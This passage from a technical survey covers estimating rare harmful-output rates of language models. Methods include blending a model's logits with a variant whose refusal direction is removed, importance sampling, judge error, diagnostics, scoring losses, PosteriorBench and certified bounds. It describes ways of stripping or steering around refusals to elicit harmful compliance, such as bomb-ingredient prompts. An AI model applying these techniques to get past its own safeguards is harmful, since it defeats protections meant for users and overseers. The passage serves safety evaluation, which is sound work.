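For a single prompt, one can extrapolate across models instead of queries. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), blend the target model with a less safe variant by averaging their logits at every token:

blended logits = α × (target's logits) + (1 − α) × (variant's logits).

At α = 1 this is the target model and at α = 0 the variant. Their target was Qwen 3 4B, and the variant was the same model with its refusal direction removed, much like the steered proposals of Angell and colleagues. The method has three steps:

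1. Starting at α = 0.95, lower α in steps of 0.05, with 10 responses at each step, until at least half of them comply with the harmful request.
2. Go back towards α = 1, drawing 13 to 100 responses at each step, until none complies.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extend it to α = 1.

They tested it on harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that Qwen had refused in all 100 attempts. The task was to identify which of these requests Qwen would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method did this as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses.

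That saving applies to sorting requests and not to estimating their rates, since estimates that were all ten times too high would give the same order. The method also did better than importance sampling, but Pernice and Aranguri used the variant itself as the proposal, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to limit the weights. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the method needs a variant in which the behaviour is more common, and that the straight line is an observation that may not hold elsewhere.

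When a single token decides between refusal and compliance, the logarithm of the event's probability should follow a nearly straight line in α while that probability is small. This is because blending changes the token's log-odds in proportion to α, and for a small probability the log-odds and the logarithm of the probability are nearly equal. When many tokens contribute, the line curves. In the twenty-token example, if the blend has a bad-token probability of 0.4, 5.7% of responses are in the event. Extending the tangent at that point back to a bad-token probability of 0.1 gives an estimate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, about 300 times too high. Starting from 0.3 instead gives an estimate 18 times too high.

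More samples would not reduce either error, whereas importance sampling from the same blends has no such bias.

### Two estimates from the same samples

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) compare extrapolation and importance sampling directly in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write secure code and estimated how often it still wrote insecure code. Their blend moves the logits back towards the original model and beyond it, until failures become common.

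They need labelled responses at only one point on this path. The probability of the event is the sum of the probabilities of all failing responses, so the slope of its logarithm is

d ln P/dα = average of d ln p_α(y)/dα over the failing responses y.

The token probabilities of both models give each term on the right. In the twenty-token example at 0.4, failing responses average 12.5 bad tokens and all responses average 8, so the slope is 4.5 per unit of log-odds. To choose where to measure, ALE scans unlabelled responses to see how far the blend has moved from the original model. It then labels 1,024 responses at the chosen point.

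Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling, for rates down to about 10⁻⁵. On one-line code completions, where each failure takes a single form, importance sampling with a proposal chosen from labelled samples was somewhat more accurate but needed about four times as many labels. On whole functions, which can fail in several ways, each method had large errors on different tasks. These are four of the twelve results, with importance sampling applied to the same responses as extrapolation:

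| Rate from direct sampling | Extrapolated estimate, relative to that rate | Importance-sampling estimate, relative to that rate | Share of the target's failures that also appeared in the blend's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.88 | 1.08 | 97% |

Importance sampling did well when the blend wrote the same faulty programs as the target, but its estimates were up to 80 times too low when the blend did not write them. It is unbiased in both cases, but in the second, 1,024 responses were too few to include the faulty programs that contribute most to the target's failure rate. Extrapolation was closer in the first two rows, although its sample did not include those programs either. Two errors may have partly cancelled. Failures that the blend rarely writes make the line too low,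 whereas bending like that in the twenty-token example makes it too high. These errors may not cancel on another task.

An auditor can't compute the last column, because that requires a sample of the target model's own failures. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore report the extrapolated estimate and check it against the importance-sampling estimate. Their evidence comes from one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

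Schwarzer and Niekum raise another argument for extrapolation, that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test. This favours forecasting from the highest scores, which needs only near misses, over blending and importance sampling, which both have to produce the failures.

### Calculating the probability from the weights

Another approach is to calculate how the whole distribution of inputs changes as it passes through the network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a fixed function to every number in the result. This method runs no inputs through the network, whereas QLD, which also models activations, has to run prompts to collect them.

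It describes the activations at each layer by their cumulants. The first two orders are the means and the covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Start with the cumulants of the input, which follows a normal distribution.
2. At each matrix multiplication, compute the new cumulants from the old ones.
3. At each fixed function, approximate the function by a polynomial and use it to estimate the cumulants of the result, up to a chosen order K.
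4. At the end, read off the mean of the output. If the last function gives 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, this mean is the probability of exceeding the threshold.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a small enough target error, the method is faster than plain sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The theorem covers polynomial functions, a fixed number of layers and random weights, and it describes the average error over those weights as the width grows.

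They tested it on rare events in networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, allowing it about as much arithmetic as 5,695 plain samples would require. At probabilities near 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, its relative error was under 30%, whereas plain sampling would have an error of about 1,000%. It was more accurate than every other method they tried down to probabilities of roughly 2 × 10⁻⁸.

A trained transformer differs from these networks in almost every respect that the method relies on. Training gives the weights structure, so the terms that the calculation drops may no longer be small. Depth is a problem even with random weights, because the K = 4 version did worse than sampling at eight hidden layers. The method also needs a known formula for the input distribution, which real prompts don't have.

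Wu and colleagues suggest splitting trained weights into a structured part and a random part, and expect that finding the structure will require a record of training. They also conjecture that, given such a record, calculation can match any estimate obtained by sampling. So far they have used their method only to train a network eight units wide to imitate a random network. It learned slightly less efficiently than it did with ordinary training, possibly because its weights were no longer random once training began.

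## Checking an estimate when the true probability is unknown

Every rare-event method defines the event by the judge's verdict. But developers care about actual harm, and when harm is rare, the judge's mistakes can outnumber the harmful outputs.

### When the judge is wrong

Suppose that one response in a million is harmful. The judge recognises all of these, but it also flags one safe response in 10,000. The share of responses it flags is then

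10⁻⁶ + (1 − 10⁻⁶) × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴,

which is about a hundred times the real rate of harm. About 99% of the flagged responses are safe. A perfect rare-event method would return 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, because that is the probability of the event as the judge defines it.

Subtracting the false-alarm rate works only if the tester knows it very precisely. To get the harm rate to within 10%, the tester has to know the false-alarm rate to within 10⁻⁷, a thousandth of its value, and measuring it that well takes about 10¹⁰ responses already known to be safe. By the 3/N rule, a judge that makes no mistakes on a more ordinary test of 3,000 safe responses may still flag one in 1,000. The false-alarm rate may also be different for text from an altered model, which is what the judge reads when the tester uses importance sampling.

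Methods that steer sampling toward high judge scores make the judge's false alarms more common along with the real harms. Even the ideal proposal would produce about a hundred false alarms for each harmful response, since it preserves the relative frequencies of everything the judge flags. A proposal trained on the score can do worse if the highest-scoring responses are false alarms. In an experiment from *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026), the prompt asks for the ingredients of nitroglycerin, and the judge checks for the names of three acids. One false alarm is a response that lists nitroglycerin itself, under another name, as an ingredient.

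To remove false alarms, people or a slower, better judge can reread the flagged responses and count only the harmful ones. This doesn't introduce a bias. With the ideal proposal, rereading about 10,000 flagged responses would give a relative error of 10%. Plain sampling would need 10⁸ responses for the same precision, but the automatic judge would also flag only about 10,000 of them. The rare-event method therefore greatly reduces the amount of generation and automatic judging, but not the amount of rereading.

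Rereading the flagged responses can't recover harmful ones that the judge missed. If the judge flags only 80% of harmful responses, the corrected estimate converges to 8 × 10⁻⁷. The missed ones make up one in five million ordinary responses, so a reader would have to read about 15 million unflagged responses for a 95% chance of finding one. A partial remedy is to lower the judge's threshold, accept many more false alarms, and reread those as well. Like the broad surrogates that Yang and colleagues prefer, this requires extra samples but misses less of the event. But a lower threshold helps only with harmful responses that the judge already scores as somewhat suspicious, and a harmful answer in cipher may score no higher than a harmless one.

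### Diagnostics that look healthy

Even with a perfect judge, a proposal can miss part of the event, and this may not be visible in the samples. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy event in a small discrete space. Their proposal concentrates on one side of the event and rarely samples the other. Most batches contain nothing from the neglected side, so the chi-squared divergence measured on them is far below its true value. The same batches give an accurate estimate of the reverse KL divergence, which Iterative Unalignment uses as its penalty, but that estimate doesn't reveal the problem either.

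The effective sample size fails for the same reason. As a fraction of the n hits, it is

(Σw)²/(n Σw²), summed over the hits.

In the earlier example, the event could occur through bad tokens or coded ones, and the proposal raised only the probability of bad tokens. The fraction measured on a typical run is about 35%, well above the 10% target in Iterative Unalignment. The true fraction, including the coded responses that the run never sampled, is about 10⁻¹³.

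Diagnostics for Markov chains can be just as misleading. Yang and colleagues ran the path-sampling method of Dorman and colleagues on GPT-2 Small to estimate the probability that a given token appears among ten tokens. They used ten chains at each of ten bias strengths and 128,000 responses per event. The estimate was 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ for a token with a reference probability of 6.2 × 10⁻⁴, and 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ for one at 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. For three rarer tokens, with reference probabilities between 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, the chains never produced the token. Yang and colleagues warn that this can happen even when the chains pass the Gelman–Rubin test, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and chains that have all missed the event give very similar results.

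An estimate that stays at half the true value over many repetitions is harder to recognize as wrong than an estimate of zero. Agreement between methods that search in different ways is better evidence of accuracy than agreement between repetitions of one method, although two methods can miss the same catastrophic outputs.

### Scoring an estimate against a known answer

Because internal diagnostics are unreliable, researchers test their methods on events with known probabilities. The results depend on how they score the error in an estimate p̂ of the true probability p.

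Most of the classical theory uses the relative squared error, (p̂/p − 1)². This error is at most 1 for any underestimate, so it is a poor guide when estimates are too low. Yang and colleagues' estimates for one GPT-2 token with a probability near 10⁻¹⁰ were widely scattered and mostly too low. They were the method's worst across tokens whose probabilities spanned six orders of magnitude. Yet by relative squared error, this token showed the method's largest improvement over plain sampling. The runs produced none of the rare, enormous overestimates that would have corrected this impression.

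Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1,

which depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities and penalises underestimates more. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, hence their calibration curve, fitted to the known probabilities. If the curve turns a zero into 10⁻⁷ for an event whose true probability is 10⁻⁸, the loss drops from infinity to 1.4. The method found nothing, and it gets the score of one that was only ten times too high.

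Parulekar and Liu avoid the calibration with their Shifted-Power Bregman loss,

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero, and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. At α = 1.5, ignoring the effect of ε, an estimate that is too high or too low by a factor of m has a loss of 2√m + 2/√m − 4. At α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss.

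Yang and colleagues instead compute |log₁₀(p̂/p)| for every repetition and report the 95th percentile. A value of 1 means that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten. With 128 samples per estimate, Iterative Unalignment's 95th percentile averaged 1.17, or a factor of 15, across 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷.

The table gives the penalty for a single estimate under each measure. The last row assumes a true probability of 10⁻⁸, and the Bregman column uses the ε that Parulekar and Liu chose for α = 1.5.

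| Estimate | Relative squared error | Itakura–Saito | Shifted-Power Bregman, α = 1.5 | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 81 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 10 times too low | 0.81 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 100 times too high | 9,801 | 3.6 | 16 | 2 |
| 100 times too low | 0.98 | 94 | 16 | 2 |
| Zero | 1 | infinite | 103 | infinite |

The percentile ignores the worst 5% of runs, however bad they are. If more than 5% of runs return zero, the percentile is infinite. The steered sampler in the cabinet-story test returned zero in 11% of its runs, so it would score no better than a method that always returned zero.

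The Itakura–Saito loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose the available evidence makes 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸ equally likely values of p. The chance that the event occurs on the next draw is then their average, about 5 × 10⁻⁷, and reporting it minimizes the expected Itakura–Saito loss. It also minimizes the expected value of the integral in the Bregman loss. But the full Bregman loss multiplies that integral by p^(α−2), so that equal relative errors give about the same loss at any rarity. When α = 1.5, this factor gives more weight to the smaller value of p, and the best report falls to 10⁻⁷. Squared error on the logarithmic scale is also minimized on average by reporting 10⁻⁷, about a fifth of the probability the forecaster believes.

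### How the penalty changes the ranking

The choice of α decides which of two methods looks better on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. GA-AMLS moves particles through activation space, and QLD recombines recorded activations. These are Parulekar and Liu's average losses over the eight prompt distributions, where lower is better:

| Model | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 | QLD, α = 2 |
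|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 17.3 | 67.3 | 670 | 7.9 |
| Two layers | 50.8 | 53.7 | 20,500 | 2,020 |
| Four layers | 27.6 | 47.0 | 4,550 | 857 |

QLD's estimates are mostly too high. At α = 1.5, an estimate a thousand times too high has a loss of about 59, and one a thousand times too low has roughly the same loss. At α = 2, the overestimate has a loss of 5.9 and the underestimate has a loss of nearly a thousand. QLD's usual errors then add almost nothing to its loss, while the few very low estimates from GA-AMLS dominate that method's average loss. In the two-layer model, hexadecimal prompts alone account for 93% of the GA-AMLS loss at α = 2.

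Parulekar and Liu suggest an α between 3 and 6 for audits of catastrophic risk, where a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm, and 1.5 for comparing methods in general. These values are reasonable as long as nobody treats a method's tendency to overestimate as a safety margin. QLD overestimates on this benchmark because of how the activations of these small models depend on one another, and in another model that dependence could make it underestimate.

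### Reference values for very rare events

All of these scores need a trustworthy p. For single-token events, Yang and colleagues get one by adding up the token's probability at every position until it first appears. The first appearance of a token v can come at only one position, so these sums average to p:

p = E[Σ P(v | prefix) × 1(v not yet in prefix)],

with the sum over positions and the average over ordinary responses. If a model gives v a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ at each of ten positions, one response is enough to arrive at 10⁻⁹. Real probabilities vary with the text, so the average takes more responses, but not impossibly many. For a Gemma-2 token with a probability of 1.08 × 10⁻⁹, about a million responses gave a relative error of 1.3%.

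The advantage over counting hits shrinks as the event becomes more complicated. When three tokens must all appear, a response contributes to the estimate only after two of them have appeared. With 512,000 responses, the relative error was 7% for the rarest event with the tokens in a fixed order (1.25 × 10⁻⁶) and 9% for the rarest with them in any order (3.7 × 10⁻⁶). For the profanity classifier, Yang and colleagues had to count hits, and the relative error was 15% to 18% at probabilities just under 10⁻⁴. Estimation is harder still when a judge evaluates the meaning of a response, because no formula gives the probability that the next token will change the verdict.

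### PosteriorBench

Comparing an estimate with a reference probability can show that the estimate is wrong, but not why. With a large enough collection of real hits, one can check directly whether a proposal covers the event. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) built such a collection for *PosteriorBench*. They sampled Qwen3.5-0.8B 50 million times on each of 20 real user prompts, which gave a billion responses of up to 50 tokens. They used text patterns to identify seven behaviours, such as profanity or a switch into Chinese. The benchmark uses 21 prompt-behaviour pairs, with probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹, and keeps 250 real hits from each for scoring.

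Xun and colleagues give a method the model and a yes-or-no check for a behaviour, and the method has to build a sampler that produces the behaviour at least 10% of the time. They count the model runs needed to build the sampler, then compare its hits (outputs that pass the check) with the original model's hits in two ways. The forward KL divergence is an average over the original model's hits and is large when the sampler gives too little probability to some of them. The reverse KL divergence is an average over the sampler's hits and is large when the sampler produces hits that the original model would hardly ever produce. A user with a new rare event can compute only the reverse divergence, up to a constant, because the forward one requires hits from the original model.

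No method was accurate with few model runs. Samplers built from system prompts or steering vectors stopped improving after about 100,000 runs, while still far from the real distribution. Simple fine-tuning on real hits caught up with them after about a million runs and kept improving. Several published training methods did no better than this baseline, except for one slightly lower reverse divergence, which was within the margin of error. In one example, the forward divergence was 3.1 for fine-tuning, 25.1 for a selected prompt and 50, the maximum score, for steering. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's criterion, importance sampling needs about exp(3.1), or 22, hits from the fine-tuned sampler and about 8 × 10¹⁰ from the prompted one.

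However, fine-tuning doesn't help someone who wants to know p. The examples it needs come from plain sampling, and a developer who has collected a hundred of them can already estimate p with a relative error of 10%.

The benchmark excludes methods that need a graded score, and it does not test Iterative Unalignment, which needs a surrogate. Xun and colleagues chose yes-or-no labels because no better signal is available for most unwanted behaviours. They found some improvements that take little compute. Mixing several good prompts lowered the forward divergence without raising the reverse divergence, and blending a poor sampler with the original model brought it much closer to the real distribution.

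### What can be certified

A certified bound holds regardless of how well a search has gone. For plain sampling, the standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson interval. If x of n independent draws are hits, the lower limit of the 95% interval is the value of p at which x or more hits would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit is the value at which x or fewer hits would have that probability. One hit in a million draws gives an interval from 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁶. No hits give an upper limit of about 3.7/n, slightly more than 3/n because the interval splits its 5% error probability between the two ends. The guarantee assumes that the tester fixed n in advance rather than stopping when the interval looked good.

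Nazeri and colleagues get lower bounds that hold with certainty, not just with 95% confidence. They treat all possible responses as a tree in which each branch adds a token, and search it for harmful text:

1. Collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt from an unrestricted model, and find the direction in activation space that separates their averages.
2. Score each unfinished prefix by multiplying its probability by a measure of how closely its activations align with that direction.
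3. Extend the best prefix by each of its K most likely next tokens, and submit the results to the judge.
4. If a new prefix is harmful, add its probability to the bound and stop extending it.
5. After half the budget, complete the most promising prefixes with the likeliest token each time.

The total probability of the harmful prefixes found by the search is a lower bound on the true probability p, because the prefixes don't overlap and the model gives the exact probability of each. A bad search direction can lower this bound, but the bound remains valid. The proof requires that a harmful prefix stays harmful whatever follows. A word list meets this requirement, but a judge that reads whole responses may not, since a response can state a dangerous falsehood and then refute it.

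When Llama-3.2-3B was asked for the ingredients of a bomb, the tree search used a budget of 1,000 tokens and gave lower bounds from 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ at a temperature of 0.2 to 6 × 10⁻⁷ at 0.8. The Clopper–Pearson interval from the same number of tokens ran from 0 to about 0.05. This comparison is biased towards the tree search, because the budget counts one token per extension and leaves out the model runs needed to score the new prefixes. Some of the bounds are also too small to matter, such as one of 3.6 × 10⁻³⁴ on Phi-4. Without reference probabilities, we can't tell how far any of the bounds fall below the true values.

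Lower bounds are easy to obtain when harm is common. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, by Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, computes statistical bounds on the probability of harm in multi-turn conversations. In one set of cybercrime conversations, the lower bound for DeepSeek-R1 was over 70%. SCARCE's guarantee against overestimates is also a lower bound.

A safety case needs a small *upper* bound, which is much harder to get than a lower bound. Finding some harmful responses is enough for a lower bound, but an upper bound has to account for every response that nobody has examined. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) also computes bounds that hold with certainty by exploring the possible responses to a prompt. Any such search has to count the unexplored probability as potentially harmful. To prove that p is below 10⁻⁶, it has to find safe responses whose total probability exceeds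 99.9999%.

The twenty-token example has about a million patterns of bad and good tokens. With a judge that reads only finished responses, certifying an upper bound of 10⁻⁶ means checking roughly 600,000 of these patterns. Finding a thousand harmful patterns would be enough to prove a lower bound of 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, but this is less than 1% of the true probability. A real model spreads its output over vastly more responses.

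Importance sampling alone can't give an upper bound below about 3/n from n draws. If n draws from a proposal contain no hits, the event's probability under the proposal is at most about 3/n, and its probability under the target model is at most 3W/n, where W is the largest importance weight. The weights average 1, so W is at least 1 and the bound is no better than the one from plain sampling. Hits with small weights don't lower the bound either, because an unseen part of the event may have large weights. A bound below 3/n requires some knowledge of the event itself, such as a proof that certain tokens must appear whenever it occurs.

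*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) puts a lower bound on a different quantity, the number of responses a model gives to a prompt before the first unsafe one. The paper treats this as a problem in survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times that may outlast the study, and uses conformal prediction, which calibrates predictions on other examples. This lets a tester learn about one prompt from the results for others. But conformal guarantees normally hold on average over prompts drawn from the same distribution, so a particular prompt may still produce an unsafe response much sooner than its bound.
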